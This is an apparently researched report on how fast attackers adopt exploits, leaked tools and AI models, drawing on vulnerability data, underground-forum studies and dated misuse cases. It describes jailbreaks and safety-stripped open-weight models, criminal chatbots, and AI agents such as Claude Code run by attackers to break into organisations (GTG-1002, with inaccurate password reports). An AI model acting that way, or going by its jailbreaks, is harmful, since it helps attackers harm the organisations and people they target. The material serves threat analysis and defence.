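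The model's predictions are easy to check. A machine attacked twice should usually suffer the same attack both times. A second attack on a different flaw in a different version of the program should be less common, and one on a different flaw in the same version should be the rarest. The model also predicts that attackers will prefer flaws that are simple to exploit and will be slow to replace the exploits they already have.

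### Two million observations

Both studies tested these predictions on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million machines for up to three years around 2009 to 2012. The 2021 analysis had about 2.3 million observations, each recording a pair of successive attacks, the time between them and the number of similar machines affected. The underlying data contained 1,573 distinct attack signatures, the patterns the software uses to recognise an attack.

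Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common type for every kind of software. The two rarer types clearly followed the predicted order for plug-ins but were about equally frequent for server software, perhaps because firewalls and other defences force attackers to keep several exploits for the same version. The statistical analysis also supported the predictions about cost and delay, although its main version explained only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

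Attackers were using two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, IE 7, which at first seemed to contradict the model. But the public exploit code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the second exploit had taken almost no work to produce. Neither worked every time, so having both gave attackers more successes. This exception is relevant to AI because it shows that mass attackers did use another exploit in the one case where adding it took almost no work.

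Allodi and Massacci also measured how long old exploits lasted. For about 800 days after a first attack, a machine was more likely to suffer another attack on the same flaw than on a new one. They therefore state that an exploit lives about two years before a new one replaces it. New exploits started to appear well before then, with a median delay before an attack on a different flaw of 117 days for server software, 214 for Internet Explorer and 454 for plug-ins, which users seldom updated at the time.

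The two-year figure does not apply directly to the present, because automatic updates now patch many vulnerable machines much sooner. By the model's logic, this should make attackers switch earlier. The data also do not identify individual attackers. Some of the old attacks may have come from abandoned infected machines or websites rather than from attackers who chose to keep the old exploit.

Allodi and colleagues also consider other explanations, including that only a handful of people could write exploits and were already working as fast as they could. The researchers doubt this because several sellers were competing on the underground markets, but they could not observe the developers directly. The effect of AI depends on which explanation is right. If attackers are holding back because new exploits are not worth the cost, cheaper exploits will speed them up only when the old ones have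 lost enough value. If they are short of skilled developers, a model that can do the developers' work could have an immediate effect.

### What happens when exploits become cheaper

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the date of switching is to cost. Suppose any new exploit opens 10,000 machines and each machine brings in $1. The old exploit also opened 10,000 machines when it was new, but that number halves every 12 months as owners update. If a new exploit costs $7,500, it would leave the attacker with $2,500. The attacker therefore waits until the old exploit opens fewer than 2,500 machines, which takes two halvings, or 24 months. In general:

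months until switching = 12 × log₂(10,000 / (10,000 − c))

| Cost of the new exploit (c) | Machines still open to the old exploit at the switch | Months until switching |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 2,500 | 24 |
| $5,250 | 4,750 | 13 |
| $3,750 | 6,250 | 8 |
| $750 | 9,250 | 1.3 |

Halving the cost from $7,500 to $3,750 cuts the wait by two thirds, and a 90% fall in cost cuts it to about six weeks. The second row is perhaps more realistic for an AI model that helps with only part of the job. If writing code accounts for 60% of the $7,500 and the model halves that part, the total falls to $5,250 and the attacker switches after 13 months.

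In this example, an exploit that costs $10,000 or more never pays for itself, however long the attacker waits. If AI cuts the cost of an $11,000 exploit to $5,500, it becomes worth developing after about 14 months. Cheaper development can therefore lead attackers to use more flaws and to move between them faster.

The example leaves out several things that would matter in practice. Faster patching makes the old exploit lose value sooner, but it also shortens the time the new one can make money. Attackers still have to deliver the exploit and turn access into money, and AI may not make those steps much cheaper. A seller who rents out a kit can also spread the $7,500 development cost over many customers, so for a customer who pays $400, that cost may already be too small to affect the decision.

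Work aversion also applies to the adoption of AI models. A criminal whose existing tools still bring in enough money has little reason to learn a new one, even if it is better. This may explain some of the delay between a model's release and its wide offensive use. That part of the delay could end abruptly if defenders make the older tools stop working.

### How widely exploits spread

The number of organisations that see attacks on a flaw shows whether an exploit is still being used against only a few targets or has become widespread, but not how many attackers are using it.

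Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* examined 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited, out of more than 18,000 disclosed that year. It used detections at tens of thousands of organisations during the six months after each flaw's publication. Only 5.9% of the 473 flaws were used against at least one in a hundred organisations, while three quarters were used against fewer than one in 11,000. The most widespread was used against one in three. Because the sensors record attempts, including those against organisations without the vulnerable product, these figures overstate successful break-ins.

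Attacks also took time to spread. On average, attacks on a flaw had reached half of the organisations they would eventually reach about two and a half months after the patch, and 80% after about six months. These are shares of each flaw's own total, so a flaw used against ten organisations counts as much as one used against ten thousand. For some flaws, that total could still have grown after the study ended. Even so, the spread was much more gradual than it would have been if every attacker had started using an exploit as soon as the first one did.

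The following year's study, Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, examined whether published exploit code affected how often flaws were exploited. It covered almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of them, 3.7% were known to have been exploited, and 1.3% fell into both groups. This implies that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without.

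There was almost 15 times as much attack activity against exploited flaws with public code as against those without it, and it affected six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, there was nearly 30 times as much activity. This second comparison was included because some simple flaws need no special code to exploit, which might have distorted the first.

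### Does publishing exploit code cause more attacks?

Publication could plausibly have such an effect, because many criminals can run code that they could not have written. But people who publish exploits, like attackers, prefer important flaws in popular software. This shared preference could produce a large difference by itself. Suppose an attractive flaw draws 100 attacks and an unattractive one draws 1, whether or not anyone publishes code. If 60% of the flaws with published code are attractive, compared with 4% of those without, the averages are about 60 and 5 attacks, a twelvefold difference that publication did not cause.

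Timing gives some evidence of whether publishing exploit code leads to attacks. In the 2019 sample, exploit code was published before the first known attack for about 70% of the flaws. For roughly a fifth, the first attack came before the code, so publication cannot have caused that attack, although it may have led to others. The researchers say that a burst of exploit code around the date of a patch probably reflects a shared realisation that the flaw is important.

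Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute also compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with flaws whose code appeared afterwards. Attack activity came an average of 98 days earlier in the first group. Organisations did not patch sooner when the code came first, taking an average of 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first. Security companies did not produce detection rules sooner either, so better detection is unlikely to explain the earlier attacks. Kenna and Cyentia conclude that early publication helps attackers more than defenders. People may also rush to publish code for the flaws attackers are already keenest to use, and the tests do not rule out this explanation for the earlier attacks.

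Leaks are better evidence, because their timing has little to do with how attractive a particular flaw is. Hacking Team's Flash exploit went from a few customers to at least five criminal kits within days of the theft, though the flaw had been just as attractive the week before. The leak revealed both the flaw and the code, so their effects can't be separated, but kit sellers clearly used the ready-made exploit and its instructions. Publication very probably increases the number of attackers, but the true increase is likely to be less than 15 times, and nobody has measured it well.

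Some public exploit code is also unusable because it is fake or booby-trapped. Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign that used booby-trapped exploit code to steal passwords and access keys from people who ran it, probably including malicious attackers as well as security researchers. Such campaigns must make some novices more cautious about downloading exploits from strangers, though it is hard to tell how many.

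### From leak to use: DarkSword

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, was used both before and after it leaked publicly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) identifies four separate users in the first few months. One group used it against people in Saudi Arabia in early November 2025. A customer of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense used it in Turkey later that month. The Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with it by December, and another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026.

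The early users did not all have the same version or the same skill. The group in Saudi Arabia made a mistake in the code that chooses an exploit, so the server sent the same exploit to every phone, regardless of its software version. The Russian group started later, but its copy could not attack a version of the iPhone software that others could already attack.

On 23 March 2026, somebody put a version of DarkSword on GitHub, according to Dataconomy. The files were simple web pages and scripts. Matthias Frielingsdorf of the phone security company iVerify, quoted by 9to5Mac, estimated that anyone could copy them and have them running on a server within minutes or hours. Before the end of March, the security company Proofpoint had linked the leaked kit to TA446, a Russian state group that had not been among the earlier users. Proofpoint told The Hacker News (2026) that the group was using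 the same version that had appeared on the Ukrainian sites. The Hacker News reported that a Chinese-speaking group had also started using the kit by the end of July.

Google had published its description of the kit five days before the leak, so TA446 might have become interested in it without the leak. But the group used the same version, which suggests that it copied the files instead of building its own. Proofpoint found the kit on one of the group's servers but, according to SecurityWeek, did not see the server deliver it to a victim. Proofpoint also did not find the parts that let an attacker escape from the browser into the rest of the phone. The lag from leak to adoption was about a week at most, but the lag to a confirmed successful attack by this group is unknown.

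### Tools that remain available

Apple had patched all the flaws that DarkSword exploits, so the leaked kit works on fewer phones as people update. Other released tools have stayed useful for longer, and some are more like an open-weight model.

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. The WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world from 12 May, 28 days after the leak. The far more destructive NotPetya used it on 27 June, within eleven weeks of the leak. The US and British governments later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. Both attacks caused enormous damage because so many organisations had not installed the patch.

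Mirai was a program that took over cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author published the source code on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, Mirai-infected devices made many popular websites unreachable by flooding Dyn, a company that directed traffic to them. In late November, a different operator's modified version knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The original authors pleaded guilty in 2017, but others have continued to build new variants for years.

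The Babuk ransomware's source code spread more slowly. It leaked in September 2021, and by December researchers had linked a new ransomware family, Rook, to it. In May 2023, the security company SentinelOne listed ten families that had used the leaked code to attack VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Most had appeared a year or more after the leak. Ransomware is useful only to someone who can also break into a network, which may be why the number of groups grew gradually. Unlike EternalBlue, the code did not depend on one unpatched flaw, so it lost little of its value over time.

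Security-testing tools are perhaps the closest precedent, because their developers intended them for legitimate work. Cobalt Strike, on sale since 2012, lets penetration testers control the machines they have broken into. Its makers vet customers, but criminals circulate pirated copies. By 2016, a bank-robbing gang was using it so heavily that researchers named the gang Cobalt. Anyone can download Sliver, a free alternative released around 2019. In May 2021, British and American agencies reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service was using Sliver.

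These dates give only upper limits on the time from release to first use, and those limits are much longer than the week or so for DarkSword. A testing tool mainly helps after a break-in, and attackers already had other programs for that, so they gained only modestly by switching. Like the work-averse attacker, they could wait without losing much.

Enforcement eventually reduced the misuse of Cobalt Strike. In June 2024, an international police operation took down 593 internet addresses hosting unauthorised copies. Fortra, which now owns the product, reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could observe had fallen by 80% over two years. This decline came more than a decade after the tool's release, and some attackers could switch to alternatives such as Sliver. Enforcement was also possible only because investigators can scan the internet for Cobalt Strike servers, which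 have to communicate with the machines they control. Investigators have no such way to find an open-weight model running on a private machine.

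## How methods and AI tools spread on underground forums

Many people who copy, rent or buy attack tools first hear of them on underground forums, websites where members discuss and trade in hacking and fraud. Some forums are open to anyone, while others require an invitation or vet applicants. *From Hackers to Founders* (2026), a report by the security company Radware, describes how forums grew from small amateur communities into large marketplaces where skilled sellers trade with less skilled buyers. Forums are also one of the few places where researchers can watch attackers discuss AI among themselves.

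### From demonstration to paid service

A method often starts to spread when somebody posts code, screenshots or an account of something that worked. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) explains what happens next with a theory Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s. In this theory, people hear of an innovation, form an opinion, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and then keep, adapt or abandon it. They adopt it sooner if it is clearly better than what they have, suits their needs and values, is easy to understand and try, and has results that others can see. A chatbot is easy to try, but forum readers can seldom check whether it helped somebody carry out an attack.

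Descriptions of a tool can reach underground forums within a day of appearing elsewhere. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that on 10 April 2026, a forum administrator described PolyEngine, a program for disguising malware, in almost the same words as a post on X from the day before. Readers still have to make the tool work, and many need help. Sophos' researchers saw members asking about everything from basic setup to attack techniques, while self-described experienced users shared prompt templates and workflows.

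Forum members who don't want to learn to use AI tools themselves can pay someone else for help. Dupont and colleagues quote a person on the forum Dread who offered $120 an hour for help choosing and setting up AI models for illegal questions. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI on others' behalf.

Sellers often release a method for free once it has become less effective, as Hughes and colleagues found for scripts that circulate on forums. Novices who rely on free material may therefore get a method only after it has started to work less well. In that case, the number of users can keep rising while the success rate falls.

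Buyers use reputation to decide which sellers to believe. The seller who announced a marketplace for stolen company data in March 2026 had written more than 400 posts over four years and received over 600 positive reactions. But a long record isn't always necessary, since two newcomers selling cheap access to AI models quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other members.

### What slows the spread

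A criminal who pays for a tool and receives nothing cannot go to the police. Forums offer partial substitutes, such as third parties who hold the payment until the seller delivers, and arbitration sections where members can complain. Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) found that successful forum markets resembled one another more than unsuccessful ones did, which suggests that trade depends on particular features. These arrangements can support large operations. Lusthaus (2025) cites DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind two major ransomware attacks in 2021, as examples of successful cooperation on a larger scale.

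Even careful buyers find new AI products hard to judge. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, members dismissed several criminal chatbots as scams. One warned that the seller of an AI system for making fraudulent phone calls could have built in a way to receive the stolen passwords himself. Members also worried about the police, since they generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with investigators. Some advised others to remove names and other identifying details from their requests.

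Police action against the forums often has only a temporary effect. Radware reports that many forums return after a takedown with a new address, better security and a more focused membership. But each closure still separates buyers from sellers they trusted.

Some attackers see no need for AI. One Dread member, asked about the craziest thing people had done with it, said he had ignored it completely because he could write code without help. Many less skilled members are content with ready-made scripts, much as the work-averse attackers in the previous section kept using old exploits. Dupont and colleagues suggest the term "change retardants" for influences that discourage criminals from adopting something new, such as rumours, fear of arrest and well-known failures.

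### Six stages in the growth of a criminal business

A method that reaches many people may still not become a profitable crime. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, analyses cybercrime as entrepreneurship and sets out six things that determine whether a new scheme grows. The table applies them to filling websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue, a common scheme that forum members described in the threads Hughes and colleagues read.

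| Stage | General meaning | AI-written advertising sites |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the scheme possible | Websites can earn money from advertising, and chatbots produce text cheaply |
| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need skills or resources | They must know how to build a site and get it into search results |
| Pathways to scale | Somebody finds a way to grow | A chatbot turns copied directory listings into hundreds of pages |
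| Bottlenecks | Some part of the work limits growth | People edit the text by hand so that search engines do not mark it down |
| Weak defence | Defenders are absent or cannot keep up | Google changes its rankings, and site owners adapt |
| Saturation | Competition or scarcity ends growth | Similar sites compete for fewer visitors, because many people now read AI summaries instead |

In this example the model makes one part of the work much cheaper, but most of the other limits remain. Criminals also struggle to fund experiments. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog where the researchers introduced their framework, notes that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new products from its profits. Many experiments end before they earn anything, so a promising demonstration on a forum is weak evidence of what will follow.

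### What 97,895 threads contained

Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, looked for signs of such growth in a large archive of forum posts. They searched for product names such as ChatGPT and Claude and for general terms such as "prompt" and "model". When a post matched, they kept the whole thread. The search found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, of which 97,895 had started since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Many of these had little to do with AI, because words like "model" have other uses.

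A computer program grouped similar threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of them as being about AI. None of the 11 passed 100 threads in any month. The program left some threads ungrouped, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI. If it missed the same share elsewhere, a topic with 100 threads in a month would actually have had about 178, which is still few for an archive of this size.

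Threads about chatbot quality and AI-written articles increased soon after ChatGPT came out. A few months later, interest rose in reselling OpenAI credits and in WormGPT and other jailbroken models, meaning models made to ignore their safety rules. Discussion of AI coding assistants grew later still.

To find out what people were doing, two researchers read 3,203 threads. About 600 came from random samples, half of them spread across the topics. A language model selected the rest as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random samples were essential because the language model had mostly selected long threads about coding, the subject it was instructed to find. Its selection alone would have made AI coding seem far more common on the forums than it was.

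People who could already program often said AI saved them time, mainly on ordinary tasks and often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners had more trouble because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask for next. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. AI had caught on mainly in schemes that already relied on mass production, such as advertising sites, social media bots and some romance scams. One of these schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, might typically earn a few hundred dollars a week.

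Their argument relies partly on finding no market for AI agents that could run criminal servers or manage networks of infected machines. When a technique works, people on these forums usually start selling tools, guides and support for it. A few skilled groups could have used agents without telling anyone, but it would be surprising if a method had become common and nobody had tried to sell it.

### What changed in 2026

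The researchers later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads to see what had changed. From January, large numbers of forum members took up Claude for coding, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. They used it mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results from it, and more people reported trouble maintaining code that AI had written.

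A market for AI skills also appeared, with members advertising and requesting them. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and one combined two companies' models in a single conversation. Some members discussed using agents, mainly for dull administrative work and running bots. AI had become a normal part of coding on these forums, but most users were not noticeably richer for it. People often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Many also reported falling prices for software work.

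The larger sample contains 77,395 more threads than the first and covers seven more months. If all the extra threads were posted in those months, matching threads appeared at about 11,000 a month, up from about 2,600 a month before. The real increase may be smaller, because the researchers drew the second sample separately and it may include older threads that were not in the first. Even so, the academic figures are consistent with a steep rise in talk about AI in 2026.

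### AI talk in nine fraud communities

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied mentions of AI on Dread, a large discussion site on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They collected posts and comments from nine Dread communities between February 2018 and January 2026 and searched for 32 AI-related terms. They assigned each community to a step in carrying out a fraud, from technical preparation to laundering the money.

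| Step in the fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquiring stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extracting the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29 per month afterwards. One hacking community accounted for 62% of all mentions. The first mention came 18 months after the release in the execution community and 27 months after it in the money-laundering community. The researchers treat these delays as a preliminary estimate of how long a new capability takes to spread from the people who discuss techniques to those who carry out the fraud.

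Estimates from such small numbers are very uncertain. If the three mentions in the execution community had fallen at random over the 35 months that the researchers count after ChatGPT's release, the first would have come after about nine months on average. In roughly one case in nine it would have taken 18 months or more, so chance alone could explain a delay that long. Five independent mentions would almost never leave a gap of 27 months, but the five in the laundering community were all comments, so several may have come from the same conversation.

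The low share of AI mentions in these two communities is better evidence than the dates. If their members had mentioned AI as often as those who discussed techniques, the first community would have had about 11 mentions and the second about 19, instead of 3 and 5. People who move money seem to have talked about AI less, though they may also have been more careful about what they wrote.

Methods might travel slowly between these groups because nearly 72% of the 50,761 accounts posted about only one step. The 8.8% active in three or more steps wrote almost half of all the content. The communities concerned with capability, stolen data and techniques shared far more members than expected by chance, while those concerned with identities, execution and extraction shared far fewer. A method can therefore become familiar to hackers while few of the people who might use it to steal money have heard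 of it.

### Criminal chatbots and the WormGPT name

Some sellers offer chatbots with no safety rules so that customers don't have to jailbreak one. The best known is WormGPT. According to Rapid7 (2026), its creator shut it down in August 2023 after heavy press and police attention, but other sellers kept using the name. The later versions share no code with the original and often just pass requests to a commercial model.

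Dupont and colleagues examined this market in the first half of 2025. Their search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163, which had 1,661 contributors across 21 forums. They left out threads on AI-generated pornography and automated cryptocurrency trading, so their figures do not show how common those uses were. Fifty of the threads discussed criminal AI products. These threads mentioned 27 products, but only six came up more than twice. WormGPT came up most often, with 13 mentions. Of the 61 threads about legal models, ChatGPT appeared in 32 and DeepSeek in 17.

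They concluded that criminals were still experimenting out of curiosity and that only a small core of innovators had real expertise. Hughes and colleagues quote a post in which people claiming to have developed one widely reported chatbot said that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

Interest in branded criminal chatbots has declined while interest in ordinary models has grown. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight counted mentions on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of the branded chatbots fell by 8.7%, while talk about jailbreaking grew by roughly three quarters. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply.

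That shift makes sense because, by late 2024, a jailbreak for a hosted model usually worked for only a few days or a week before the provider blocked it, so a tutorial soon became useless. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on every downloaded copy. Some forum members go further and remove the safety training from the model itself. In 2025, many members thought the models they could run at home were too slow and weak for serious work, which would have limited the appeal of these more durable methods.

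### Stolen and resold access

Criminals who prefer hosted models can buy stolen access to them. Programs connect to these models with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes criminals collecting these keys on a large scale from configuration files on compromised systems. An attacker with a supply of keys does not need to register and can switch to another key when a provider cancels one.

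Sellers offer access to AI models for far less than the official price. One seller in the 2025 threads charged $80 for a Google account with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month. In 2026, a reseller called CloseRouter offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens (small pieces of text), about 95% below the official price of $1.12. Some of these offers are fraudulent, and Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in fake sales of Claude access in 2026.

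Pogorelec describes MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking program whose buyers paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, set a spending limit and supply a list of targets. The seller needs no model of his own, and the owners of the keys pay for the attacks. The seller claimed that the program had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the figure. If the program works, a customer can hear about AI agents and be using one the same afternoon, without learning how to jailbreak or operate a model.

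### Why security companies report faster change

In March 2026, the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint (2026) reported a sharp rise in discussions about AI and a rapid shift from curiosity to building malicious agents. Bitsight found that AI discussion rose 45% over the seven months it studied, while mentions of agents and two related subjects rose 67%. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, sum up their advice to industry, policymakers and the police as "don't panic".

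Security companies and academics are partly measuring different things. The companies mostly report growth in discussion of AI, while the academics ask whether AI has changed how criminals work and what they earn. Discussion can rise steeply while crime changes little, and the academics' own thread counts suggest that both may have happened.

The measured growth also depends on the comparison. Mentions of AI on the forums Bitsight tracked rose by 45%, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49% in the same period, so AI mentions nearly tripled relative to ransomware mentions (1.45 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.8). A company could truthfully report either figure. Takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware mentions.

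Security companies have a commercial reason to stress new threats, and they seldom publish enough detail for others to repeat their counts. But they can monitor forums and channels that most academics cannot. Flare, which supplied data to Dupont and colleagues and employs one of the three researchers, was collecting posts from 170 forums and more than 87,000 Telegram channels in November 2025. Its sources include forums that vet their members.

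Academics explain their methods more fully and have less to gain from raising alarm. But the researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde used only forums that anyone can join, and much of their conclusion depends on how they interpreted what they read. They are also openly critical of AI hype, which could lead them to give too little weight to scattered signs of success. Their later sample ended on 10 July 2026. According to the FBI, ARTEX, the attack tool that has caused the most concern since, appeared that same month, so the sample contains little or nothing about it.

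The academics' conclusion about technical attacks seems better supported for the period up to mid-2026, because they looked for successful use and found very little. The companies are probably right that interest and access were growing quickly.

### Why posts are a poor count of users

People post about AI tools for many reasons besides having used them, such as to ask for free access, repeat the news, advertise or impress others. On Dread, posts about AI drew extra attention where the subject was still unusual. In the communities that dealt in stolen data, they received a median of 8 comments, compared with 4 for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI was a common subject, they received no more comments than other posts.

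Forum discussion of a method can also decline while people continue to use it. Threads about automating articles with AI peaked early and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign of success, since people had less to ask once they had worked out how to do it.

An AI tool can have far more users than forum threads about it. In the Cambridge archive, fewer than 25 threads at a time mentioned WormGPT, but a 2026 breach of a service with that name exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users. Some of those users were presumably researchers, journalists or curious people who never attacked anyone, so the customer list is not a count of threat actors either.

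Skilled groups are the hardest to observe on forums, because they have little reason to give away a method that earns them money or to attract police attention. Check Point Research believes that forum debates about which model to use reflect the less skilled end of AI adoption. Dupont and colleagues judged almost a third of the threads they studied to be technically advanced, but they warn that experts may share common knowledge and keep the valuable parts to themselves. Some of the apparent criminals are undercover security analysts, who have to post regularly to be accepted.

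### Estimating a lag from posts

A simple calculation shows how silence affects the dates. Suppose n people are using a model for attacks, and each has a probability p of describing it openly in any given month. The average wait for the first such post is then:

months until first post = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If each user of a method has a 2% chance per month of posting an honest account of it, the first account takes about ten months on average to appear with five users, and just over one month with 100. The first honest account on a forum therefore tends to appear after the method has reached a fair number of people, and it can come long after the first use.

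Posts can still put useful limits on how long misuse took to spread if researchers date each kind of post separately. Suppose a model comes out on 1 March. Members mention it the same day, somebody posts a working jailbreak two weeks later, and a seller offers a tool built on it in July. In October, two unrelated customers describe break-ins they carried out with the tool, in enough detail to be convincing. Knowledge of how to misuse the model then took at most two weeks to reach the forum, and a packaged tool took about four months. Adoption had begun by October at the latest, but it could have started much earlier because users don't have to announce it.

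After that, the share of posts describing actual use is a better measure of spread than the first such post. Researchers need to keep the same set of forums throughout, since adding a busy new forum would look like growth. They also need to record which version of a model people mean, because mentions of "Claude" over three years cover many releases. Where providers have records of banned accounts for the same model, comparing the dates of those records with the dates of the posts would give some idea of how long users waited before posting about their use.

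## What has been observed after particular AI models were released

A few AI models and tools have both a public release date and a dated first case of misuse, so the lag between the two can be calculated directly instead of from forum posts.

| Model or product | Released | First documented misuse | Lag | Who was responsible | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (open weights) | June 2021 | Mid-2023: sale of the WormGPT chatbot, reportedly built on it | About 2 years | Forum seller | Forum advertisements |
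| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 21 December 2022: file-encrypting script posted on a forum | 3 weeks | Forum member | Researchers reading the forum |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open weights) | 12 November 2024 | 10 July 2025: LAMEHUG malware | 8 months | Probably a Russian state group | Malicious emails to Ukrainian officials |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 20 January 2025 | 21 January 2025: access through stolen keys | 1 day | Traders in stolen access | Researchers examining a proxy server |
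| Claude Code | 24 February 2025 (preview) | July 2025: data theft and extortion | About 5 months | A criminal | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 July 2025 | February 2026: PROMPTSPY malware | About 7 months | Unknown | Samples uploaded to a malware-scanning site |
| ARTEX | July or August 2026 | August 2026: break-ins | Days to several weeks | Criminals and state groups | Official and company investigations |

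Only the Qwen, Claude Code and ARTEX cases clearly count as adoption, meaning use in real offensive work. The shortest lag was one day, for DeepSeek-R1. The security company Sysdig found the model on a proxy server that gave its users access through other people's keys. That was theft, but it doesn't show that anybody used the model to attack something else. The ChatGPT case is also weak. Check Point found a forum member sharing a script that he said OpenAI's model had helped him write, and there was no known victim.

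In the cases with stronger evidence, attackers took months to start using a model. ARTEX is the exception, but it is a ready-made attack tool that runs on models attackers could already use, so they had much less to work out.

The LAMEHUG malware arrived as an attachment to emails that appeared to come from a Ukrainian ministry. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence. It contained plain-language descriptions of a few tasks, such as listing the computer's hardware and copying documents. It sent these to the Qwen model and ran the Windows commands that the model returned. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, so the model probably added little beyond making the malware harder to recognise.

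PROMPTSPY is Android malware that sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen and gets back the places to tap or swipe. ESET, the security company that discovered it, found that the malware used these instructions to stop the phone from closing it. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the operator can give the model other goals, and that the malware can record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's phone, so it may still have been a test.

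### GTG-1002

In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In mid-September Anthropic detected a larger operation, which has become the best-known misuse of the tool. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled it GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them.

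Guru and colleagues describe how the attackers connected Claude Code to open-source penetration-testing tools so that it could run them itself. Claude mapped dozens of internet-facing services, then exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it send commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected keys and access tokens and used them to reach further machines. It adapted when it met unexpected systems, and it compressed tens of thousands of internal records for download. People chose the overall direction and directed the final download.

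Anthropic said at the time that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

This case shows that a lag can be uncertain even when both dates are known. Mid-September was nearly seven months after the preview of Claude Code but less than four months after its general release on 22 May. Anthropic also changed the models behind the tool during that time. If the attackers were using Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August, the lag for that model was about six weeks. Guru and colleagues name the product but not the model version, so the lag for the specific model used could be anywhere from about six weeks to nearly seven months.

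### Why short lags and famous cases dominate

The table contains only models with known misuse. Hundreds of other models have no entry, either because attackers ignored them or because nobody noticed the misuse. Recent models can appear only if their lags were short, which makes attackers seem to misuse newer models sooner. The same bias makes attackers seem to exploit recent software flaws faster.

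Publicity further skews the published record toward fast cases, because misuse of a model released last week is more likely to be reported than misuse of a two-year-old model. Suppose attackers eventually use 40 models, ten of them within a month of release and 30 after more than six months. If researchers document eight of the ten fast cases but only six of the 30 slow ones, 57% of the published cases will be fast, compared with 25% of all cases.

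Late discovery has the opposite effect, especially for open-weight models running on private machines. In two of the open-weight cases in the table, the attackers used models running on someone else's machines. LAMEHUG used a copy of Qwen hosted by the company Hugging Face, and the DeepSeek-R1 users got access with stolen keys. Both groups left traces that a private copy would not have left.

More private use was reported in 2026, but without the details needed to calculate how long after a model's release it began. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, which would have kept its requests away from the companies that monitor commercial models. The investigators who found DeepSeek Flash models on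 copies of ARTEX named only the model family, not the version.

Sometimes investigators can tell that AI was involved but not which model. The first criminal zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop bypassed the second login step in a web administration tool. Google had high confidence in AI's involvement because the code was full of textbook explanations and contained an invented severity score. Google did not think the attackers had used Gemini and did not name another model.

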